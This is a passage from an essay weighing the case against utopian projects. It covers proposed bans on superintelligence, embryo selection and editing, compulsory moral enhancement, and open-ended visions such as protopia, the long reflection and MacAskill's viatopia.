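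The next month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a detailed draft treaty. Under it, countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used for GPT-4 in 2022. They would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and restrict research that could make AI training more efficient.

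Amodei asked for less in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and as of early October no treaty limits the development of superintelligence.

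| Control | Whom it restricts | How long it lasts | Who can challenge it | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's freedom tags | Everyone | As long as the danger does | Only the bodies that oversee it | With great difficulty, if rulers misuse it |
| Nuclear safeguards | States and nuclear plants | Indefinitely | States | A state can leave with three months' notice |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developers of superintelligence | Until scientists and the public agree | Not specified | It names conditions for lifting the ban |
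| Draft treaty | Owners of powerful chips, and some AI researchers | Perhaps decades | Mainly states | With difficulty, if members use force against those who leave |
| Amodei's first step | Companies that agree to it | As long as they keep to it | The companies | Very easily |

None of the AI proposals calls for anything close to a camera on everyone. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and depends on chips that very few companies can make, so inspectors could find it without reading anybody's messages. The voluntary measures provide too little control, because a company under pressure from a rival can drop them when they matter most.

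A ban might not stay narrow, though. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about three. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary offices, and superintelligence would start to resemble Bostrom's bomb of glass and metal. The draft treaty restricts research to slow this trend, but governments would then have to decide which ideas computer scientists may work on. Such a treaty could give safety researchers more time, but a permanent one would probably need more and more surveillance.

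Caplan guesses that the chance of lasting world totalitarianism is 25 per cent if only one country remains and 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall. If he is right, and such a tyranny would be exactly as bad as extinction, a world government would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. A treaty between independent countries would be worth having even if it cut that risk by only one point, as long as it raised the risk of tyranny by less than that. If lasting tyranny would be worse than extinction, the reduction would have to be larger in both cases.

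A ban on superintelligence could also make tyranny less likely, because AI that replaced soldiers and officials might let a ruler hold power indefinitely. This benefit disappears if the governments that enforce the ban exempt their own laboratories. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly exempted five countries, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

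## Does the argument apply to radical human enhancement?

Radical enhancement would take people's abilities, lifespan or character far beyond the present human range, whereas controls on weapons or AI restrict what people may build. The Soviet government tried to remake people through schools and labour camps, and eugenicists tried to do it through sterilisation. Both largely failed. Critics of enhancement fear that genetics and brain drugs will work better. Its defenders reply that individuals and parents, not governments, would make the choices.

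### Power over people who aren't born yet

The writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that humanity as a whole never gains power over nature. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. The owners of aeroplanes can refuse to carry other people, or bomb them, and people who use contraception decide whether later people will exist. He concluded that man's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

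Breeding and conditioning would extend this power over later generations. If one generation could choose its descendants' character, everyone born later would have to live with the choice. Even within that generation, Lewis expected a few hundred planners to decide for billions. He didn't assume these "Conditioners" would be wicked. But teachers in the past had passed on moral standards that they also had to obey, whereas the Conditioners would decide which standards people had. He thought they couldn't use those standards to make that decision, so they would have nothing to guide them.

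Lewis's point about power is stronger than his point about standards. Parents who decide how to raise a child also rely on values from their own upbringing, and Lewis's planners could do the same. But his picture of one generation ruling all the others requires changes that nobody can reverse. If the techniques survived, grandchildren could undo what their grandparents had done, unless the grandparents had also removed the wish to undo it. His picture also requires a small group of planners, because a million couples choosing separately would have great power over their own children without any of them controlling posterity.

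The philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied a similar worry to individual families in 2001. A girl whose parents push her to become a pianist can argue with them and eventually give up the piano, but she can't undo the choices they made about her genes. As Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* explains, he thought someone who designs a child shapes her identity "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way". She might find it harder to see herself as the author of her own life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can reasonably assume the child would agree to it.

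Nobody chooses their own genes, though, and some of what parents do after birth is also irreversible, such as giving a child her first language. Habermas's claim is partly a prediction about how designed children would feel, and the nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. Susan Golombok's team at Cambridge followed children born through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy, and reported in 2023 that at age 20 they were as well adjusted as other young people. But their parents had not chosen their talents or temperament. Habermas's argument is more convincing for character than for health, since a strong immune system doesn't stop someone from rejecting her parents' plans, but being made docile might.

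### Hopes that technology can act on

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with actions whose effects were mostly local and short-lived. Modern technology, he wrote, gives ordinary decisions a utopian scale because its effects are vast, cumulative and often irreversible. His examples included longer life, control of behaviour and genetic engineering. He also criticised Ernst Bloch, whose hopes for a transformed humanity he considered dangerous now that people had the means to act on them.

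Jonas drew two rules from this. The first is that when the stakes are this high, we should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of happiness. The second is that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence or essential nature to make life better, although a statesman may risk a great deal to prevent something terrible. The second rule is stricter than Popper's advice, because it would rule out some gambles even if the odds were good.

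The second rule makes sense for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. It is much less clear for humanity's "essential nature". People disagree about whether dying at eighty is essential to being human, and those who think it isn't would say a treatment for ageing prevents something terrible. The first rule can also forbid too much, because a pessimist can imagine a disaster following from almost any invention, including vaccines.

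*Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012), by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, compares transhumanists' descriptions of the future with medieval stories about Cockaigne, a land with walls of sausages, and with the alchemists' search for an elixir of life. For instance, Bostrom imagines a 170th birthday on which you feel stronger than ever and listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak. The philosopher David Pearce predicts that our descendants will share "a sublime and all-pervasive happiness".

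Hauskeller objects that transhumanist descriptions of a better world partly take the place of arguments, though he doesn't think dreaming of such a world is wrong. He thinks the descriptions hide the fact that nobody knows what life would be like after radical enhancement, and make our present lives look miserable by comparison. Some transhumanists also present enhancement as humanity's natural destiny, which makes it seem pointless to ask whether we want it.

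Hauskeller's best example is Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2004 that the potential benefits of enhancement were comparable to the nearly infinite harms its opponents imagined, and so dismissed the case for precaution. Agar's argument again weighs harms against a boundless good. Hauskeller notes that Agar had changed his mind by 2010 and embraced precaution. The fact that such a description misleads people is a reason to ignore it when estimating the technology's risk, though it doesn't show that the technology would turn out badly.

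### Improvement without a final state

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) answers some of this in advance. He writes as a happy future being who asks present humans to bring him into existence. The being urges them to defeat ageing and death, expand their minds, and replace suffering with well-being. But he says he can offer "no blueprint for Utopia, no timetable or roadmap", and that Utopia is not a form of social organisation. He also fears that its pursuit "will bring out the worst in you", and recommends engineering happiness slowly until people have the wisdom to do it well.

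Unlike plans such as the Khmer Rouge's, the letter contains no enemies and no call to seize a state, but it does create pressure to hurry. Near the end, the writer defines guilt in Utopia as the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner", which makes anyone who asks for more testing responsible for the delay.

The philosopher Max More, who helped found modern transhumanism, rejects the word "utopia". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he complains that critics confuse continual improvement with a longing for a perfect, unchanging state, though he allows that Pearce's goal of abolishing all suffering may be an exception. He calls his own goal "extropia", which moves further away as people approach it. His principles include an open society, decentralised power and personal choice, and his theory of knowledge comes from Popper.

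The argument against utopian projects starts from a fixed end state, which an open-ended goal doesn't have. But as Hauskeller points out, H. G. Wells had already said that a modern utopia must be "not static but kinetic", so open-ended goals are part of the utopian tradition too. Trotsky also expected endless improvement, and he supported a dictatorship. Max More's commitment to an open society is therefore a better protection against dictatorship than his dislike of perfection.

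Transhumanists disagree about how society should be governed. *Cosmos-Politanism*, a study of transhumanist political thought since the First World War, describes projects ranging from a Marxist world state to a society run entirely by markets. Max More mentions that some transhumanists on the left may favour a world government, which in one scenario a superintelligent machine would control. We can therefore infer very little about what powers someone would give a government from their wish to overcome ageing.

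### Parents as the planners

The most developed defence of enhancement leaves the decision to parents. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argued that parents may give their children "general-purpose means", such as a better memory or stronger resistance to disease, which are useful whatever a person wants to do in life. They thought the state should not impose an ideal of the perfect person, but should protect children from harm and take account of the unfairness if only the rich could pay. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Agar similarly argued that the state should stay neutral and let parents follow their own values, provided that they didn't take away the child's ability to reject those values later.

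Leaving the choice to parents answers much of the historical objection. Neither Carrie Buck nor the patients on Germany's sterilisation list had any choice, and officials applied one standard of fitness to everyone. Thousands of parents with different values would make different choices, and they could learn from each other's mistakes.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that some defenders of enhancement can't keep this separation. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, examines John Harris and Julian Savulescu, who both argue that parents have a moral obligation to enhance their children but deny that governments should force them. Sparrow makes three arguments against them:

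1. If parents ought to have the child with the best prospects, then in any given environment there will nearly always be one best set of genes, and all parents ought to aim for it. In a racist or sexist society, the "best" child may be a white boy.
2. If a good outcome creates the obligation, then other people should help to bring it about. Harris and Savulescu should at least want the government to run a "better babies" campaign, as the old eugenics societies did.
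3. When the benefits are large enough, some coercion will be justified too. Suppose a genetic change makes children resistant to an infectious disease without making them immune. Parents who refuse it help the disease to spread, as parents who refuse a vaccine do.

Savulescu answers the first argument by saying that we should fight injustice with social reforms, not by changing children's genes. Berlin would answer instead that if a musical life and an athletic life are good in ways that no common scale can rank, there is no single best child. Sparrow's second and third arguments don't need such a ranking, but they apply only to people who think enhancement is a duty. A parent who only wants permission to use it can accept both. In *Fear of a Female Planet*, Sparrow (2011) adds that when Harris answered an earlier criticism, he judged parents' duties by what would enhance "society" or "the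 species". That standard is much closer to Galton's view than to Agar's.

Competition could also lead parents to make similar choices without any duty or government requiring them to. Suppose a university admits the top 10 per cent of young people on an exam, and an enhancement raises a child's expected score by half a standard deviation.

| Who uses the enhancement | Chance that an enhanced child gets in | Chance that an unenhanced child gets in |
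|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10% |
| One child | 22% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | – |
| Everyone except one child | 10% | 4% |

Every family has a reason to use the enhancement, but when all do, nobody's chance is better than before. A family that refuses cuts its child's chance by more than half. Sparrow considers this market pressure the real danger, since parents may end up with "no choice but to make use of" the technology. The problem is worst for advantages that depend on other people lacking them, such as height. But competition isn't always wasteful. Resistance to malaria is valuable even if everyone has it, and a more intelligent population might make discoveries that help everybody.

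Sex selection shows what can happen when social pressure pushes many parents toward the same choice. After ultrasound became cheap in the 1980s, many parents in China, India and South Korea aborted female fetuses, although their governments banned the practice. Fengqing Chao and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sex selection had prevented about 23 million girls from being born worldwide since 1970. South Korea recorded about 116 boys for every 100 girls in 1990 but returned to a normal ratio by around 2007, as the law, women's employment and attitudes to daughters changed.

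This sex-ratio imbalance arose without a plan or total control, so it doesn't fit the argument against utopian projects very well, but it does show that parental choice can reproduce a society's prejudices on an enormous scale. South Korea's recovery is encouraging, but it took almost two decades, and parents there could return to the old ratio simply by no longer selecting their children's sex.

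### Compulsory moral enhancement

In a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent could increase existential risk. It is usually easier to kill a thousand people than to save a thousand, and scientific progress keeps increasing the number of people who could kill that many. Intelligence speeds up this progress without making anyone kinder. They say human morality evolved in small groups, so we care far more about friends and relatives than about strangers or future generations.

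Persson and Savulescu concluded that researchers should look for safe methods of "moral enhancement", which would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* describes the aim of moral enhancement as helping people to live together "in more peaceable, generous, and just ways". Persson and Savulescu thought that any such methods should probably be compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

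Suppose again that the world has about 8,000 willing attackers. If nine-tenths of them took a fully effective drug, 800 would be left. So if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, moral enhancement would have to be as close to perfect as Bostrom's surveillance. Milder moral enhancement might still help with problems such as climate change, where cooperation from most people is enough.

No such drug exists. One candidate was the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting. But in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch volunteers favour other Dutch people over foreigners. Researchers have since had trouble repeating many of the early oxytocin results. A treatment that increased loyalty to one's own group could make war more likely.

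Harris, who supports most other kinds of enhancement, rejected moral enhancement. In "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011), he argued that being good requires the freedom to do wrong, and that people behave better mainly by reasoning better. He also argued that aggression isn't always bad, since someone may need it to stop a murderer. Persson and Savulescu replied that a very kind person who finds cruelty unthinkable isn't less free than other people, and that making more people like her wouldn't take away their reasons for acting well.

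That reply seems right about a person who is already kind, but it leaves out whoever makes other people kind. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that reads everybody's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone who decides to commit a terrible crime. They argued that people who never form such an intention would remain free. Sparrow answered in 2014 that nobody would be free, because everyone would live under the power of whoever controlled the machine, as a slave does even with a kind master. He also thought that any real technology for shaping people's motives was much more likely to be used for ill than for good.

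Sparrow's reply seems to me to defeat the case for compulsion by any government we know of. Persson and Savulescu accept that unenhanced people would have to develop and apply the treatment, and could misuse it. A ruler who could make citizens more cooperative could also make them more obedient, and would probably call both moral progress. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, prefer "new forms of democracy and participation" to enhancing people so that they behave better. New institutions won't stop every lone attacker, but they leave citizens able to object to them.

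### Choosing among ten embryos

Present practice is far from radical enhancement. The method closest to the market is embryo selection. A couple having IVF creates several embryos, and a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each. A computer adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a "polygenic score" for a trait such as height or intelligence. The couple then chooses which embryo to implant.

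In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues worked out how much this could achieve. The expected gain over an average embryo from the same couple is roughly

*gain* = *m* × *s* × √(*R*²/2),

where *m* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws is expected to be above average, *s* is the trait's standard deviation in the population, and *R*² is the share of the variation between people that the score predicts. The division by two is there because siblings differ less in their scores than strangers do.

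For ten embryos *m* is about 1.54, and for IQ *s* is 15. The best scores of 2019 predicted about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence, so the gain was 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 points. Many patients have fewer than ten usable embryos, and with five the gain falls to 2.8. Karavani and colleagues put the typical gain at about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. In large families with grown-up children, they also found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

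| Embryos | *m* | IQ gain if the score predicts 5% of variation | IQ gain if it predicts 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 13.8 |

Better scores help more than extra embryos. Companies now claim that their scores are much better than those from 2019, but the figures in both columns of the table are optimistic. Scores for intelligence partly pick up the effects of upbringing, which siblings share, so they predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. They also work less well for people without European ancestry. For comparison, siblings differ by about 12 IQ points on average.

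Selection could become more powerful if scientists learned to make eggs from ordinary cells. *Human enhancement for whom* points out that parents could then choose from thousands of embryos. In September 2025, researchers in Oregon reported making egg cells from human skin cells. After fertilisation, however, fewer than one in ten developed for six days, and those had abnormal chromosomes.

Companies already sell embryo selection. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling embryo reports that include predictions of intelligence for about $6,000, and a third company, Herasight, entered the market. American federal law doesn't restrict which traits parents may select, but the American College of Medical Genetics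 and Genomics said in 2024 that clinics shouldn't yet offer such predictions for choosing embryos. British clinics may test embryos only for approved serious conditions. Even so, the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients had obtained their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to Herasight.

Editing could in principle do more than selection, because it can add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The edits didn't match the natural variant he was trying to copy. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A mathematical model published in *Nature* in January 2025 predicted that editing a small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of several common diseases, but it assumed that scientists knew which variants cause the diseases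 and could edit all of them safely.

Investors are funding embryo editing anyway. In late 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million for research, and the *Wall Street Journal* named Altman among its backers. Preventive and a rival, Manhattan Genomics, both say they want to prevent disease. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering trials of embryo editing for pregnancy. In May 2025 three international scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium.

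### Which proposals resemble the disasters

Enhancement proposals differ most in who decides and in whether anyone can refuse.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can refuse? | One standard for everyone? | How easily could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult takes a drug against ageing | The adult | The adult | No | Usually by stopping |
| Parents screen embryos for serious disease | Parents | Parents | No | Later parents can choose differently |
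| Parents edit embryos for intelligence | Parents | Parents, but not the child | Perhaps, through competition | Only with further editing |
| The state promotes the "best" children | Officials and parents | Parents, under pressure | Yes | As above |
| The state requires moral enhancement | Officials | Nobody | Yes | Only if people still want to |

Compulsory moral enhancement is the form of enhancement most like the historical disasters, although it is meant to prevent a catastrophe. It would give officials power over everyone and could change the people who might object. Peng Dehuai was stubborn enough to write to Mao with his criticisms, and he might not have written if the government had treated its officials for stubbornness. Popper's warning that planners who change people can no longer test their plans applies fully here.

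A government could start a moral enhancement programme with prisoners rather than the whole population, and make treatment a condition of release, as Swedish officials did with sterilisation. Since 2019 Alabama has required some people convicted of sexual offences against children to take drugs that suppress testosterone as a condition of parole. Whatever its merits, that law shows that legislators are willing to use drugs to control the behaviour of people who have little power and few supporters.

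Even without force, a state campaign for better children would share some features with eugenics, because officials would have to decide which children are better. Parents using gene editing to raise a child's intelligence would be less like the historical cases, because no planner would impose a design. But the child still couldn't refuse, a mistake could pass to her descendants, and competition could lead many parents to make the same mistake before anyone noticed it. Small trials would limit the damage, though the children in them would still have to live with the results.

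Even if transhumanism has roots in eugenics, the argument against utopian projects gives little reason to oppose screening embryos for a fatal childhood disease, or an adult's choice to take a treatment that lets her live to 150. Longer lives would still have the political drawback Caplan pointed out, since a dictator could take the same treatment and live longer too.

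## Pursuing large improvements without a fixed end state

Someone who accepts the argument against utopian projects can still hope to end poverty or cure ageing. Popper wanted great improvements too, and thought limited reforms were the safest way to get them. More recent writers have looked for approaches that are bolder than piecemeal reform but still avoid a blueprint for society. These writers differ on how much people know, how far people will agree, and who should hold power.

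### One per cent a year

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that gets only slightly better each year, perhaps by one or two per cent. Compounded over a century, one per cent a year makes a society 2.7 times better off, and two per cent makes it 7.2 times better off. Kelly expects progress to keep creating problems, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity. He thinks AI will cause the greatest problems yet, but he believes that each round of problems and solutions leaves people with a few more choices about how to live.

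As a policy for technology, this is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering. People use an invention, measure its harms and invent remedies, which have harms of their own. Nobody has to agree on an ideal society or give a planner special powers. The method assumes that people will notice a harm in time to do something about it. Kelly himself says it will take decades to understand the benefits and drawbacks of large language models, but companies are adopting them much faster than that.

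Kelly's practical advice is to increase people's options and avoid reducing them, for example by investing in science and staying out of wars. This advice is too simple for dangerous technologies, because publishing the recipe for a deadly virus also gives people more options. Kelly admits that protopia works only if no catastrophe interrupts the compounding of small improvements. At one per cent growth a year, a war that destroyed half of what people had built would set them back 70 years. He therefore supports asteroid tracking and nuclear monitoring, both attempts to plan for disasters nobody has yet experienced.

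MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, agrees that utopianism has a bad record but thinks protopia can't guide people through the arrival of superintelligence. Many huge problems would arrive at once, and people solving them one by one would need some way to decide which comes first. For example, governments would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer. He worries that protopians would take the quick benefit at the expense of the long-term future.

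Popper's advice to fight the worst evils first sets priorities, but it works badly for comparing a disease that kills people every day with a catastrophe that may never happen. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, asked for examples in which protopia and viatopia would recommend different actions. One might be an AI company's offer to run a country's hospitals for free, under a contract that no later government can cancel. A reformer who looked only at waiting lists would sign it, but Popper would refuse because he cared about whether people could correct their mistakes. He and MacAskill are therefore closer than the essay suggests.

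### Steps that nobody can take back

A small step can be irreversible. In 1935 Australian scientists imported about a hundred cane toads, bred them and released their young in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia, where they poison the animals that eat them. There are now probably more than 200 million.

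A calculation shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a new technology has an 80 per cent chance of producing benefits worth 10 a year and a 20 per cent chance of causing harm worth 30 a year. A government planning for the next twenty years can permit the technology now, or wait five years for research that will reveal whether it is harmful. If the government permits it now, any harm becomes obvious after a year.

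| | Expected value if permitted now | Expected value after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The government can withdraw it | 154 | 120 |
| Nobody can withdraw it | 40 | 120 |

If the government can withdraw the technology, it should go ahead, because it risks only one bad year. If nobody can withdraw it, waiting is worth three times as much as going ahead. But the advantage of waiting depends on the research being informative. If the government learned nothing in five years and then permitted an irreversible technology, the expected value would fall to 30, because the government would have given up five years of benefits without reducing the risk.

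The calculation also assumes that the government knows in advance which changes it can reverse. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described why this is a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, too much depends on it. A city could have restricted cars fairly easily in 1910, but by 1960 its residents had moved to suburbs they could reach only by car. Delay is also irreversible for people who die before they can benefit from a technology.

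Reversibility is therefore a useful test, but it isn't enough on its own. I would ask whether people would discover a mistake in time, whether anyone would have the power to stop it, and whether the people already harmed could recover. The cane toads failed the second test, and sterilisation laws failed the third.

### Many communities and a right to leave

Nozick avoided the need for a single plan by letting people choose what kind of society to live in. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked and fill it with people, who could also create worlds and leave for one they preferred. People would immediately leave a world in which everyone served its creator. A world would be stable only if its members couldn't think of a better one that would keep them as members. Since real people can't create worlds, Nozick proposed communities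 that people could found, join and leave.

Nozick thought nobody knew enough to design the best society, so it was better to try many and let people abandon the bad ones. He called this a "filter", as opposed to a design. He also doubted that one society could suit everyone, and illustrated this with a long list of people that included Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Yogi Berra. According to Ralf Bader's *The framework for utopia*, Nozick wanted to show that a minimal state could be an inspiring "meta-utopia", or setting for many utopias. A minimal state protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else.

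Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* explains that the state would stop communities from attacking each other and protect the right to leave. To do this, it would have to be stronger than any community. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that a real state "has a life, and interests, of its own", which Nozick's account can't explain. A defence of Nozick on the same blog, *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, replies that he only had to show that an idealised state was consistent with his framework.

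That may be enough to defend Nozick's theory, but anyone who wanted to set up the framework would have to use a real state. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, argues that even the idealised version of his justification of the minimal state fails at every step. People who don't share Nozick's theory of rights could still support the framework because it keeps the peace. But they would need courts, elections or rival powers to stop its enforcer from imposing a favourite utopia.

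Children are the hardest case, because Nozick's communities could be highly illiberal and children don't choose where they are born. Nozick acknowledged that children must somehow learn about other ways of life, but that their own community might think it important to keep this from them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at about fourteen. Justice Douglas objected that the Court should have asked what the children wanted, since a child who leaves school early may never be able to live outside the Amish community.

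Adults can be stuck too, if they are poor or ill, or if leaving means losing their children. Helping them would take schools, shelters and money, and Nozick's minimal state isn't allowed to tax anyone to provide these. So either the framework needs a larger state than Nozick's, or many people can't use their right to leave.

### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then undertake a "long reflection", in which people would debate what a good life is and work out what kind of society would be best before doing anything irreversible. The proposal requires very little knowledge at the start, but it assumes that people will learn a great deal later.

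It also seems to assume that careful thought will bring people closer together. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports that MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse doubt this themselves. Many people now agree on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth, but once they are rich enough to pursue their ultimate goals, they might find that those goals have little in common. People may also start from different values, reason in different ways, or not care what they would conclude on reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse put some hope in moral trade, in which each side does something the other values. For example, one group might give up factory farming if another agreed to protect forests. But a group could also threaten to do what the other finds most terrible.

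The long reflection would also give somebody a lot of power, because preventing irrevocable steps means watching everyone capable of taking one. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would need a strong world government. Such a government would have an interest in deciding that the reflection wasn't finished. MacAskill now says the reflection might not need to last long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly. That would shorten the government's rule, but if AI did a thousand years of philosophy in one year, most people would have to take the conclusions on trust.

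### MacAskill's waystation

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works, he defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares humanity to hikers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but can see that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

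The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests similar goods for a whole society:

- plenty of material wealth
- advanced science and technology
- ways of cooperating that prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- trade that benefits both sides
- hardly any risk of catastrophe

He adds a list, which he calls provisional, of conditions that would help a society to steer itself. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise its debates so that better arguments win. Its decisions should help people achieve what they value, and it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

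The goods on the first list, such as wealth, technology and the absence of nuclear war, would be just as useful to a dictator. The second list therefore has to rule out dictatorship, but David Mathers, another commenter, noticed that it didn't mention concentrated power. A month later, in an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill said he strongly favoured distributing power. He argued that any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, that the people who reach the top are often cruel, and that nobody pushes a supreme ruler to think again. The interview's summary still lists how widely to spread power as an open question.

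Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. I think MacAskill has a good answer for the first list, since literacy and low disease are useful in almost any society, but a weaker one for the second. As the commenter Wei Dai pointed out, people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether a debate had been organised well. Wei Dai thinks settling this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, convincing enough that everyone accepted it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter said that expecting "we" to reach a useful consensus was itself utopian.

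Simon suggested letting markets decide, with taxes on pollution and other harms, and rules to prevent any one superintelligence from dominating. This would need less agreement. Ord replied that even a market without failures guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That could still be true if one person owned almost everything while eight billion lived in misery. Simon accepted that redistribution would be an important part of the plan, which means people would still have to agree on how much each person should get.

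In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Taken literally, this definition raises a different concern, because it could give a government a reason to risk everyone's lives. Suppose a society has a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, the society's expected value is 60 per cent of the best, so it qualifies as a viatopia. A society certain to reach a future 40 per cent as good as the best would not qualify.

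MacAskill's alternative, for people who don't think anyone can measure value like this, is a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That is safer, but under both versions we would judge the present by how it affects an enormously valuable future. Brobin explains why this matters to him. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving but will then achieve only a tenth of what it could, removing all risk of extinction gains 2 per cent of the best future's value. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives gains 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. The tenth is an assumption based on the view that even a paradise might miss most of the possible value if it never spread beyond Earth. Viatopia has no fixed end state, but it can still make present lives seem to matter little by comparison.

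### Who protects the arrangements?

Viatopia must be hard to overturn, so someone must have the power to protect it. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin raised the difficulty that MacAskill wants to lock in an open-ended process without locking in an outcome, which requires lock-in to be possible for the process but avoidable for the outcome. MacAskill agreed that there was a tension. He uses "lock-out" for commitments meant to keep choices open, such as a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain a permanent advantage, and he thinks humanity isn't ready to decide who should own space.

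Such a ban would have to stop every government and company with a suitable rocket for more than seventy years. The enforcers could also refuse to lift it in 2100, or go first themselves.

MacAskill also cites the US Constitution, which protected an adaptable process. But it protected some outcomes as well. Article V barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and it still says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The first rule was an explicitly temporary commitment of the kind MacAskill recommends, and it kept choices open for slave traders. People who write the rules of an open process can easily build their own interests into them.

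West Germany's constitution of 1949 is a more encouraging example. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, and it lets the constitutional court ban parties that try to destroy the democratic order. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. It has no army and depends on other institutions to obey it. The constitution has lasted more than 75 years without anyone holding total control, though West German courts convicted several thousand people for communist activities, many of them nonviolent.

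A global version would be harder to keep in check. Forethought has studied how a coalition of countries might build superintelligence, an idea some people online called dystopian. MacAskill doesn't clearly prefer this to leaving the work to private companies, but he thinks it would be safer than a project run by the United States alone. If each of five democracies had an independent 20 per cent chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 0.03 per cent. The chance of at least one becoming authoritarian would be 67 per cent, so the others would need some way to restrain it. The risks wouldn't be fully independent either, since a war or a depression could affect all five countries.

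MacAskill's work gives another reason to expect strong enforcement. Suppose a million people each care slightly about ending poverty and much more about themselves. Each would gladly give up a dollar if everyone else did too, because that would raise a million dollars. But each would do even better by keeping the dollar while the others paid. He says it's unclear that even superintelligence would solve this problem, which seems to be a reason for having a "leviathan" that can make people keep to the agreement. Governments already do this when they collect taxes, and the danger depends on whether voters can still replace whoever does the enforcing.

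### A mosquito that can't be recalled

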